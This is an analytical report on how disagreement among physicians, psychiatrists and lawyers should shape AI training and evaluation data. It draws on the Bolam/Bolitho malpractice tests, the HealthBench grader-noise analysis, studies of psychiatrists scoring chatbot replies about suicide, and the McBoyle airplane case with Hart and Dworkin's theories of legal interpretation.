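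American law has moved further from professional custom. *Modern Malpractice Law*, an Iowa Law Review article from the early 2000s, found that many states were letting juries decide, with experts' help, what a reasonable physician would have done. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the law guide many courts, revised its standard so that juries can sometimes override custom. But Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

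### Applying the test to a contributor's answer

The English cases amount to a two-part test of a minority opinion:

- **Peer support:** does a real body of competent practitioners hold this view?
- **Sound reasons:** have they weighed the risks and benefits, and do their reasons survive scrutiny?

On the invented panel of psychiatrists, Moreno was outvoted four to one when she preferred the long reply, which puts the crisis line last. Under this test, that doesn't count against her. The developer would look beyond the panel for psychiatrists who share her view. One of the three whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed leaned toward her view, but one interview doesn't establish a body of opinion. Moreno would also have to show that she had considered that some people might stop reading before the crisis line. If she had, and still judged that more people would call after the long reply, her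 answer would be in the defensible range.

The other four would need to say whether they would merely have chosen the short reply themselves or think no competent psychiatrist would choose the long one, which is the question McNair left to the jury about Randall. Psychiatrists who merely prefer the short reply can still accept Moreno's choice. The stronger view is a claim about the profession, which the developer can check. A form that only records which reply they think is better doesn't show which view they hold.

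Suppose another psychiatrist, Lund, sincerely believes that a chatbot should answer any mention of suicide with a poem, because a few of his own patients have liked poems. This idiosyncratic view fails because it lacks peer support. A concurring judge in the Pennsylvania case wrote that an isolated expert cannot rely on his own belief alone, and *Gala v. Hamilton*, a later case there, contains a similar statement about one individual's teachings that others had not adopted. Requiring peer support may exclude correct views, since Lund could be right and every new treatment begins with very few supporters. But a developer who accepted Lund's answer on his word alone could not distinguish him from a crank.

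Hall passes both parts, even though choosing the short reply served his own interest. Many competent psychiatrists would choose the same reply, for reasons that survive scrutiny even though they aren't his. *Biased but Reasonable* (Gilboa, 2023) describes the same gap in American negligence law. A doctor may choose the less intensive of two accepted treatments because of an unconscious stereotype about the patient, and the patient has no claim because the treatment is within the accepted range. Gilboa adds that statistics may show that a hospital treats Black patients less intensively than white ones, but they rarely prove that bias decided a particular case. A developer would have the same difficulty with Hall, and might detect a lean across his answers to many contested questions but not from any single answer.

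The test does rule out the dead phone number that all five psychiatrists approved. Even if nobody in the profession checked such numbers, the reasoning in Hucks v Cole would apply, because calling the number takes almost no effort and the risk is grave. Courts have applied similar reasoning to lawyers. Keown cites a case in which Hong Kong solicitors were liable for a loss even though they had followed the usual local method of transferring property.

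### Where the analogy fails

A court using this test can decide who is liable without finding out which expert is right. Neil McCulloch, whose family brought the 2023 case, died at 39 when fluid around his heart stopped it from filling. His cardiologist had not offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. One expert testified that the drug would have reduced the fluid. Another saw no benefit for a patient who wasn't in pain, and some risk to his stomach. The trial judge found neither opinion unreasonable. At most one of the experts was right about whether the drug reduces such fluid, but no clinical trial had settled that question, and the court did not need to settle it. A developer who trains a model on both opinions may therefore be training it on a false answer, even though both are legally defensible.

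McNair warned the jury not to judge a decision made in 1954 by what doctors knew in 1957. That is fair to the doctor, and it would be fair to a contributor whose answer later research overturns. But a model may keep giving the answer long after it has been overturned, so the developer has to remove it even though the contributor did nothing wrong.

Courts can also examine an opinion better than most developers can. Randall made his important concession only when someone questioned him in person. Expert witnesses in English courts owe the court a duty that overrides any obligation to whoever pays them, although partisan witnesses remain a problem. They also usually testify about somebody else's conduct. Hall is in effect both the defendant and the only witness, so the good-faith requirement applies to the person with a reason to hide his motive.

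Critics argue that the test is too deferential even with these safeguards. Fordham points out that judges in other cases simply decide which witnesses are more convincing, but under this test they must in effect condemn the losing experts as irresponsible. She thinks this makes it almost impossible for a patient to win. That goes too far, since Mulheron cites later cases in which expert support did not protect the defendant. In one, staff had passed cervical smears as negative despite visible abnormalities. But such cases are uncommon, as Lord Browne-Wilkinson intended.

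Keown's objection is more serious for training data. He argues that courts deferred to doctors on matters outside medical competence, such as whether to tell a patient about a small risk of paralysis before an operation. The court in Montgomery later accepted much of this argument. Psychiatrists' training likewise gives them no special authority to choose which values apply to the suicide question. If a body of psychiatrists supports a view about those values, that shows the view is common in the profession, which is a weak reason to build it into a chatbot.

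The case for deference is stronger on clinical questions. Lord Browne-Wilkinson argued that judges can't normally assess medical risks and benefits without experts, so a judge who overrules competent doctors is more likely to add a mistake than remove one. The same is true of a generalist reviewer who overrules a specialist's answer. McNair gave the jury another argument, quoting Lord Justice Denning, that if courts made doctors liable for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients. Contributors who expect reviewers to reject any minority answer have a similar reason to avoid giving one.

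## Clinical judgment: where doctors' disagreement comes from

A court can accept two conflicting medical opinions without asking why the doctors disagree. An AI developer has more reason to ask, because more information resolves only some disagreements.

### Pathologists reading breast biopsies

Even a biopsy needs a pathologist to read it, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a large American test of how consistently pathologists do this. Each of 115 pathologists read 60 breast biopsy slides. Three specialists had already set a reference diagnosis for each slide by reading them all separately and discussing those they disagreed on. The pathologists matched the reference on 75.3% of readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it).

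The reference diagnosis is not ground truth. Before their discussions, all three specialists agreed on only 75% of the slides, and the researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than anyone else's.

The test also had a much higher share of difficult slides than a pathologist normally sees. Atypia made up 30% of the test, but makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports an estimate that a panel would confirm 92.3% of single-slide diagnoses overall, a high figure because most biopsies are easy to read. By the same estimate, the panel would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, downgrading 53.6% and upgrading 8.6%.

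At least nine months later, 49 of the pathologists read the same slides again.

| Reference diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement with other pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to a milk duct) | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists contradicted their own earlier diagnoses of atypia almost as often as they disagreed with their colleagues. A disagreement between two pathologists over such a slide is therefore weak evidence that they hold different views, since either might have given the other's answer on another day.

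### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Borgohain and Mariathas sort this variation with terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

- **Level noise** is a difference in overall strictness. One pathologist diagnoses atypia more often than her colleagues across all slides.
- **Pattern noise** is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. Two pathologists diagnose atypia equally often, but on different slides, because each gives weight to different features.
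- **Occasion noise** is a difference between one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times.

If the three are independent, their variances add up:

variance among judgments of one case = level + pattern + occasion

Researchers can measure level noise if each judge handles many cases. To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, they must show the same judge the same case twice, as the biopsy researchers did.

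Calling all of this disagreement "noise" is misleading, because pattern noise includes any stable difference in how two experts treat a kind of case, even if each has good reasons. An expert's lean on a single topic also counts as pattern noise. Averaging many judgments reduces all three kinds of noise, which helps when experts disagree because a pathologist was tired, but it can also erase a considered minority view.

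### HealthBench: 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. Its rubrics give each criterion between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI also asked physicians to judge whether answers met individual criteria, so that it could compare their judgments with those of an AI grader, GPT-4.1. The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

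Borgohain and Mariathas analysed those judgments. A case in their data is one conversation, one AI answer and one criterion, which a physician marks as met or not met. There were 29,511 cases and 34 criteria. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgments, and they split on 22.5% of cases. A statistical model then divided the variation in the verdicts among three sources:

| Source | Variance | Share |
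|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the residual) | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share measures level noise, and its square root is a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If the average physician passes 76% of answers, roughly two-thirds of physicians pass between 69% and 82%. Removing the votes of the seven physicians whose grading stood out most lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would have gained almost nothing by dismissing them.

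The criterion's share mainly reflects that answers meet some criteria more easily than others. But when Borgohain and Mariathas modelled whether physicians disagreed on a case, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation.

They interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but this overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the case itself. Even if all the physicians agreed on every case, some answers would meet a criterion and others wouldn't, and the residual would include that difference.

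Their published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians judging the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. Subtracting 0.0043 for differences in physicians' overall leniency leaves about 0.106, or 58% of the total variance, for pattern and occasion noise. The remaining 0.042 of the residual, or 23% of the total, reflects real differences between answers. Disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest component, but it is closer to three-fifths of the variance than four-fifths.

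The researchers found little that predicted which cases physicians would dispute. The rate of disagreement did not differ reliably between any two of the 26 medical specialties. A model that used a numerical summary of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted disputes no better than chance. Physicians seemed to disagree just as much on cases in their own specialty, although the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged. Disagreement was rare on answers that almost every physician passed, but this is partly true by definition, because the study used the same votes to measure an answer's quality.

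The number of graders also limits the analysis. In 94.1% of cases, there were exactly two graders, so when they disagreed, nobody can tell which one held the minority view. Two graders will also miss many disputes. If 80% of physicians would pass an answer, two chosen at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and the case will look undisputed. The share of cases on which a sizeable minority of physicians would dissent may therefore be well above 22.5%.

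### Missing information and uncertain medicine

In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Uncertainty is reducible if more context or a clearer question would remove it, and irreducible if the medicine itself is unsettled. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians disagreed on conversations of each kind.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
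|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The chance of a split is 28% with reducible uncertainty and 13.2% with no uncertainty, so splits are about 2.1 times as common with reducible uncertainty. The odds of a split are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.389 with reducible uncertainty and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.152 with none, a ratio of about 2.55. This ratio is larger than 2.1 because odds grow faster than probabilities.

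A second set of labels supports the same conclusion. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases in which the user had given too little context, and on 25.8% of those in which the user had given enough.

Yet the type of uncertainty explains only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. The two results are compatible. Physicians agreed on 72% of cases even when information was missing, so the type of uncertainty is a poor predictor of which cases they will disagree on.

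A developer may care more about how many disputes better questions could prevent. The table implies about 1,636 disputed cases. If physicians had split on only 13.2% of the cases with reducible uncertainty, about 506 fewer cases would have been disputed, a drop of 31%. This assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, which can't be confirmed from the labels. But the estimate suggests that supplying that information could help much more than a reader would expect from the 3.4% figure, even though most disputes would remain.

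Surprisingly, whether the medicine was settled made no difference to how much the physicians disagreed. This is probably because they were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. Doctors who disagree about a treatment can still agree that an answer was right to call the question open. In the McCulloch case, the two experts disagreed about whether an anti-inflammatory drug would have helped, but both might have accepted an answer that said no trial had settled the question.

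The dispute rates support this explanation. The three groups together have a rate of 19.2%, the same as the study reports for HealthBench's cluster of cases on hedging, which concerns how an answer expresses uncertainty. The labelled cases therefore probably come from that cluster. If so, physicians largely agree about how to talk about unsettled medicine, but the result is little evidence of whether they agree on the medicine itself.

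### What to do when information is missing

Doctors can also disagree about how to proceed when information is missing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four AI models reply. Two independent clinicians reviewed a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. They judged whether each reply acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, instead of answering as if nothing were missing.

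One clinician credited 52% of the replies and the other 70%. They agreed on 74% of them, for a kappa of 0.47. These percentages imply 13 disputed replies, of which the more lenient clinician credited 11. Careless slips would rarely be so one-sided. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have followed two defensible policies. One is to insist on asking questions before advising, and the other is to give conditional advice while admitting what is unknown. The criterion didn't specify which was better.

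Most of the deletions cut a word in half, which weakens this explanation. One left the user asking "Is doing only 1 line of coke s", and a model replied that the question seemed cut off, guessed the rest and answered it. Of the 38 replies to messages cut mid-word, the stricter clinician credited 42% and the other credited 68%. Of the remaining 12 replies, the same clinician credited 83% and the other 75%. The whole gap between them therefore comes from visibly broken messages. They may have differed only over how to treat an obvious technical fault, a much narrower question than whether to advise a patient with an incomplete history.

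The study also can't show that the deletions increased disagreement, because the clinicians didn't judge replies to the complete messages. Afrasyab, who founded the company that paid for the work, served as a third rater, but the figures above use only the two independent clinicians' ratings.

Developers who use AI models as graders face the same policy choice. Four models graded the same 50 replies and credited between 66% and 84% of them, in each case more than the stricter clinician did.

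### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Which physician did the grading made little difference in HealthBench, but it made a large difference in Jafari and colleagues' study, where three psychiatrists scored 360 replies about mental health.

The researchers wrote 90 messages, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. The psychiatrists scored the replies without knowing which model had written them, then each gave a 45 to 60 minute interview. Agreement between the psychiatrists' scores was poor on every factor, with intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.30.

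The paper's summary describes suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, but the paper's detailed figures show slightly more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Those replies had an average deviation of 0.602 points, against 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. All six of the most disputed individual replies concerned suicide or self-harm. Suicide was also 0.137 points more disputed than attention deficit disorder, although the 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.024 to 0.256, so the difference could be very small.

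Jafari and colleagues trace the scores to three clinical philosophies. One psychiatrist put safety first, and another cared most about whether the user would keep talking and seek help. The third emphasised culture and held that a reply suitable for one community could be completely wrong for another.

Their best evidence comes from the factor called boundaries. The culture-minded psychiatrist gave nearly every reply a 2 for lacking an explicit reminder that it came from an AI. The safety-minded psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the culture-minded one gave 163 of those a 2.

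The rubric's wording probably widened this gap. A score of 2 was for a reply that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 was for one that stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply that had no disclaimer but sensibly recommended a professional fitted neither description, so one psychiatrist could reasonably choose the lower score and another the higher. Asking about the disclaimer and the referral separately might have removed much of the disagreement.

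Jafari and colleagues doubt that refining the task would help. A better rubric would not end the disagreement over what an AI must disclose, but it would turn it into an open dispute over how many points a disclaimer deserves.

The case for a single coherent outlook is weaker on harm. The culture-minded psychiatrist gave the highest average scores for both the severity and the likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, on scales where 5 means no harm. By that rubric, she saw less danger in the replies than the other two raters did, but also found the replies less adequate. Those judgments could still be coherent, but Jafari and colleagues interpret her harm scores differently. They take them to mean that she saw the most danger, which would fit her low marks elsewhere.

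The interviews also came after the scoring, and the researchers used them to explain patterns they had already found. People can sincerely give reasons that did not determine their scores. A stronger test would have each expert describe their approach before scoring, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, and then check whether it predicts the ratings. The researchers also chose the three psychiatrists for their different specialties and outlooks, so three chosen at random might have differed less. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study can't measure occasion noise.

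By contrast, the clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, who reached a reliability of 0.77, trained together and filled in a form with 30 specific items for each conversation. They also received feedback on their agreement as they worked. The three clinicians assigned to each conversation were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, so they may have shared more assumptions than clinicians from different employers would.

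Even there, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, "High Potential for Harm". The rubric partly explains this, because a single serious failing was enough for the worst rating. If one clinician noticed that a crisis line was missing and another didn't, they could give opposite ratings.

### Why a small physician effect can hide a lean

Differences in study design explain part of the contrast between HealthBench and the psychiatrists. HealthBench's physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on fairly specific criteria, which leaves less room for personal standards than scoring empathy from 1 to 5. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that the yes-or-no format may have hidden some variation. Their 186 physicians also graded answers from across medicine, while the three psychiatrists all worked on one sensitive subject.

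The two findings also measure different things. HealthBench's 2.4% describes a physician's leniency averaged over everything that physician graded. The psychiatrists' scores show how much such an average can conceal:

| Average score | Engagement-minded psychiatrist | Culture-minded psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 3.94 | 4.73 |
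| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| The other four factors together | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| **All eight factors** | **3.76** | **3.64** |

These two psychiatrists differ by 1.41 points on boundaries and by about 0.8 points in the opposite direction on harm. These differences largely cancel out, so the overall difference in the bottom row is only 0.12 points.

The same can happen in HealthBench. A physician might judge all 34 criteria equally often and grade like her colleagues on 33 of them, but pass 30 percentage points fewer answers than they do on the last. Her overall pass rate would fall by only 30 / 34, or about 0.9 points, which is far too little to notice when physicians' rates typically vary by 6.6 points. The 2.4% therefore rules out large differences in overall leniency among most of these physicians, but not a strong bias on one topic. Hall, the invented psychiatrist with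 a stake in short replies about suicide, could favor those replies, grade everything else fairly, and still have an ordinary overall pass rate.

HealthBench's data contain a hint that physicians differ in how strictly they apply particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, the share of variance due to the criterion alone fell by half. If the lost half reflects physicians applying the same criterion differently, these differences account for about 8% of the variation in verdicts, more than three times the share due to physicians' overall leniency. Borgohain and Mariathas mention this result only briefly, among the limitations, so it needs a fuller analysis.

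Nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement in HealthBench is stable, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this estimate on pathologists rereading slides with atypia, which is a very different task. Their first recommendation for future work is to show physicians the same case again in a later session.

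A developer could do this with its own contributors at little cost by asking them the same few dozen contested questions again some months later. If contributors often change their answers, collecting and averaging more judgments will help. If they repeat their earlier answers, more judgments will mainly show how common each view is among the people the developer hired.

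## Legal interpretation: when there may be no single right answer

Some disagreement among doctors comes from missing information, but lawyers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what the law means, as American courts did in a case about a stolen airplane.

According to the prosecution, an airport operator named William McBoyle had a pilot steal an airplane in Illinois in 1926 and fly it to Oklahoma. A jury convicted him under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which made it a crime to take a motor vehicle across state lines knowing it was stolen. The Act listed cars, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, then added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The question on appeal was whether that phrase covered an airplane.

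McBoyle's lawyer argued that a vehicle travels on land, and that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as those listed, a doctrine called ejusdem generis. The appeals court rejected both arguments in *McBoyle v. United States* (Tenth Circuit, 1930). It reasoned that dictionaries defined "vehicle" broadly enough to include ships, and that an airplane serves the same general purpose as a car. It also reasoned that the final phrase had to add something, because "automobile" already covered the known motor vehicles on land. One of the three judges dissented, according to *Comment on Recent Decisions*, a law review note of the time.

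Less than seven months later, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). Justice Holmes conceded that the word "vehicle" can be stretched to cover aircraft, but said that in everyday speech it suggests something that moves on land. Airplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody mentioned them when Congress debated the Act. Holmes added that a criminal law should give fair warning in words that ordinary people understand.

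### Hart: a settled core and an open penumbra

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this case to explain how such disagreements arise. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he argues that people could not communicate rules unless general words had some standard instances that nobody doubts. These instances form a word's core of settled meaning. A stolen car driven from Illinois to Oklahoma falls in the core of "motor vehicle".

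The penumbra around the core consists of cases that share some features of the standard instance and lack others. An airplane has an engine, carries passengers and rolls on wheels before take-off, but it is built to fly. If an airplane is a vehicle, then McBoyle broke the law, but logic can't settle whether it is one. A judge has to decide, and Hart thinks a sound decision depends on some view of what the law ought to achieve.

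Hart criticises judges who hide this choice. Such a judge might notice that a car runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and then treat those features as the definition of a vehicle in every context. That definition excludes the airplane and includes an electric toy car, and the judge may believe that logic produced the result. Hart accepts that a judge might reasonably prefer the ordinary meaning in a criminal case because it is fairer to the accused, but he calls this a social policy too.

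Hart didn't think the penumbra made law uncertain in general. As Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020) notes, he accused more sceptical lawyers of exaggerating how often legal rules leave the answer open.

The American scholar Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words settle even the core cases. Schauer, in the New York University Law Review, recounts Fuller's reply to another of Hart's examples, a rule against vehicles in a park. Fuller asked about patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe the rule was meant to keep it out. Similarly, under the 1919 Act, a police officer who drives a stolen car back across a state line to its owner does what the words describe, but few people would call her a criminal. If Fuller is right, a reviewer can't tell settled questions from open ones from the words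 alone.

### Dworkin: a right answer that nobody can prove

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin began publishing his objections to Hart in 1967, and Shapiro describes legal philosophers as almost obsessed with the debate ever since. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) argues that a legal question may well have a right answer even when lawyers are deeply divided, a view he admits is unpopular.

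He begins with concepts such as "crime" and "valid contract". A judge has a duty to decide one way if the concept applies and the other way if it doesn't. Lawyers don't recognise a third status between committing a crime and not committing one. So McBoyle either broke the 1919 Act or he didn't, however hard it was to tell.

Dworkin argues that the law can settle the case even though "vehicle" is vague, because a statute's effect also depends on the rules for interpreting it. Suppose those rules say that a vague statute changes the law only in cases its undisputed meaning covers. Then McBoyle goes free, because it is doubtful that "vehicle" includes airplanes. Holmes's principle of fair warning has much the same effect. Dworkin himself would ask which reading best serves the principles and policies that justify the statute.

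Disagreement also doesn't show that there is no answer. Dworkin points out that there can be a truth about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower even though historians can't prove it either way.

Dworkin is convincing about vagueness, but his argument is weaker when judges disagree about the rules of interpretation themselves. In McBoyle's case, the principle of fair warning supported one reading, and the need to avoid making the final phrase redundant supported the other. Dworkin treats such disagreements as further facts to weigh, and thinks ties are extremely rare in a mature legal system. But while there is a fact about whether someone killed the princes, whatever anyone thinks of the evidence, it is less clear what would make one legal principle outweigh another if thoughtful judges still disagreed after hearing every argument.

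### Was the losing lawyer wrong?

Suppose two lawyers, Adams and Baker, were asked in 1926, before either court ruled, whether the Act covered airplanes. Adams wrote that it did, and Baker wrote that it didn't.

On Hart's view, neither answer was an error if its author gave good reasons for it. Adams would have made an error by writing that the Act *plainly* covered airplanes, because that would have misstated how settled the law was. On Dworkin's view, one contributor was wrong from the start, but not necessarily incompetent. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, explains that Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who has unlimited time and always finds the right answer. Ordinary judges and contributors may miss it.

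Neither theory allows a reviewer to mark Adams wrong just because the reviewer would have answered differently. The Bolam and Bolitho cases lead to the same practical rule for doctors. The theories differ on what it means when reviewers eventually agree. On Dworkin's view, they may have discovered the answer, so paying for more argument could make the data more accurate. On Hart's view, they have made a choice, and a dataset that records only their choice hides the fact that the question is open.

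### What a court ruling changes

A court's authority can give a legal question a ground truth, whereas a clinical trial can only show whether a drug works. The Supreme Court's ruling of 9 March 1931 changed what American lawyers could correctly tell their clients. After that, anyone who advised that the 1919 wording covered airplanes was wrong, because every lower court had to follow the ruling. Even a follower of Dworkin who thought the Court had made a mistake would have to tell clients that the wording didn't cover airplanes.

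The Bolam judge's warning against hindsight applies here too. Scoring the 1926 answers against the 1931 ruling would mark Adams wrong, although two of the three appeal judges later agreed with him. For some months before the 1931 ruling, Baker's answer was the risky one. A lawyer in Oklahoma who told a client in late 1930 that the Act didn't cover airplanes, without mentioning the appeal ruling, would have misstated the law in force there at the time.

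Legal answers also hold only for a particular place, statute and date. Holmes noted that a tariff act of 1922 used "vehicle" for conveyances on land and in the air, while another in 1930 expressly excluded aircraft. "Is an aircraft a vehicle?" therefore had at least two correct answers in American federal law. Congress could also have changed the answer under the theft statute at any time by adding the word "aircraft". If a training example omits the jurisdiction and the date, a reviewer may be unable to check it.

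Lawyers are also paid to argue one side. Harry Brown represented McBoyle in both courts. His argument about land vehicles lost in 1930 and largely prevailed in 1931, but it was competent both times, as was the prosecution's case. Brown's argument would be a good demonstration for "write the defence's argument", but a misleading one for "does the Act apply?", because it leaves out the best reasons on the other side. A reviewer who sees only the text can't tell whether a one-sided answer reflects the assignment or the contributor's bias, so the instruction has to stay attached to the answer.

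### Plain errors and contested readings

Many legal mistakes have nothing to do with the penumbra. Suppose a lawyer in April 1931 is writing about what the Act covers.

| What the lawyer does | Type of problem | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a court decision that doesn't exist | Plain error | Search the published reports |
| Relies on the 1930 ruling without mentioning the reversal | Plain error | Look up the later history of the case |
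| Relies on a statute that the legislature has repealed | Plain error | Read the law in force on the relevant date |
| Applies Missouri's traffic law to the federal charge | Plain error | Read the charge |
| Argues that the Act covers a stolen motorboat | Contested reading, though a weak one | No ruling yet, so weigh the reasons |

Whether the law covers a motorboat is contested because the Supreme Court ruled only on aircraft. Holmes's reasoning about land vehicles counts strongly against including it, but the appeal judges had expressly included motorboats.

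The first four problems are errors under either philosopher's theory, and a careful clerk with access to the records could find them. They remain errors even when the conclusion is right. Training a model on an answer that correctly puts airplanes outside the Act but cites an invented case would teach it to invent cases. A vote among lawyers could miss such errors, just as the five psychiatrists missed the dead phone number.

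However, it isn't always so easy to tell when someone has chosen the wrong body of law. Two bodies of law may use the same words, and lawyers can disagree about which one a court was applying.

### Earlier evidence from European courts

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the human rights convention that an applicant invoked, the specialists predicted the outcome and highlighted the text that supported their prediction. Their highlights matched poorly, with an average kappa of 0.24. Some of the mismatch may be stylistic, because two lawyers can rely on the same event and highlight different sentences about it.

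The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to missing legal context. The specialists didn't know which complaint was the applicant's main one or which part of a long article the applicant relied on. Task designers can supply those details, so this disagreement is weak evidence for a penumbra.

A year later, *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) examined the votes of the court's own judges. Of 17,604 votes, each on one article in one case, only about 7% were split. About 60% of the split votes in the court's seven-judge chambers had a single dissenter. Judges discuss a case before they vote, while annotators usually work alone, and many cases raise questions that the court has already settled, so the low rate of split votes doesn't mean that judges agree more than other lawyers do.

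A model trained to predict the court's decisions scored 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous votes and 53.7 on split ones, although the test included only 112 split votes. The judges also disagreed more when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper reports, because the test statistic of −1.89 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the printed 0.006.

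*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held et al., 2025) tested a common claim that Czech judges are formalistic, meaning they keep to the wording of rules and avoid arguments about purpose or fairness. Four trained law students, led by a doctoral student, labelled the arguments in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. At least two people labelled each decision independently.

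Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, depended heavily on the type of argument. It was about 0.95 for arguments from earlier cases, which a reader can usually recognise from a citation, but only about 0.2 for arguments from practical consequences. For arguments from the wording of a law, it fell from 0.54 in the first part of the work to 0.28 in the second, so the annotators didn't agree more with practice.

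Holmes's opinion shows why these labels are hard to apply. When he wrote that a criminal law should give fair warning in common language, he was arguing from both ordinary meaning and a principle of fairness. One annotator might record both types of argument and another only one.

Koref and colleagues judged that most disagreements had good reasons on both sides and that clear mistakes were rare. They had already tried better definitions, more examples, flowcharts and repeated revisions, with only modest gains on the worst categories. This is evidence that the disagreements came from the legal concepts rather than careless work. But they don't report how many disagreements were reasonable, and the people who made that judgement had also designed the categories.

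A senior member of the team settled every disagreement. For the overall label (formalistic or not), the annotators first discussed their differences and proposed a solution, but the senior member could overrule it even if all the annotators had accepted it. The final dataset therefore depends partly on one person's reading, although the team also published every original label.

### The French study: 1,015 passages and three readers

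*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that show how much one such person can matter. The study examined how French courts apply the Civil Code without citing it. Holmes did something similar in the American case when he read the Act's final phrase in light of the list before it, much as the defence's doctrine recommends, without naming the doctrine. Lawyers could disagree about whether he applied it.

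The researchers collected 182,155 decisions from first-instance civil courts. They removed passages with words such as "article" or "law", and used a small language model to match the rest to similar articles of the Code. This produced 40,566 passage-article pairs. They then used OpenAI's o3 model to check whether each passage applied the article's rule, instructing it to answer no if in doubt. 4,206 pairs passed this check, and a legally trained member of the team picked 1,015 of them.

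Three of the researchers, all trained in French civil law, served as annotators. The first two judged every pair independently and could open the full court decision.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: yes** | 425 | 83 |
| **First annotator: no** | 256 | 251 |

The two annotators agreed on 676 pairs, or 66.6%, for a kappa of 0.33. The first accepted 50% of the pairs and the second 67%, so much of the disagreement came from how readily each said yes. The task was also unusually hard because it included only pairs that o3 had already accepted. In a separate sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the same annotators disagreed on only two.

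The third annotator settled the 339 disputes and decided "no" in 314 of them, or 92.6%. Of these, 147 were rejected because the passage only described facts or a party's claims, and 61 because the court had applied a special body of law instead of the Civil Code. The other 106 fell into a residual category, so almost a third of the 339 decisions have no recorded explanation.

One dispute concerned article 1219, which lets a party refuse to perform a contract if the other side's failure is serious enough. A court wrote that a company had not been shown to be permanently without electricity, so its complete refusal to perform was unjustified. The first annotator did not think the judge was applying the requirement of seriousness, but the second and third did. The disputed sentence both reports a finding about electricity and applies a rule.

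Another concerned article 1361, on what can replace written proof. A court had described a copy of a loan offer as only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from that article. The second annotator said yes. The first said no because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof, and the third agreed. If that is right, the second annotator chose the wrong body of law. The error would be less clear-cut than applying Missouri's traffic law to a federal charge, because the court used the Civil Code's own words and somebody had to work out where one code stopped applying.

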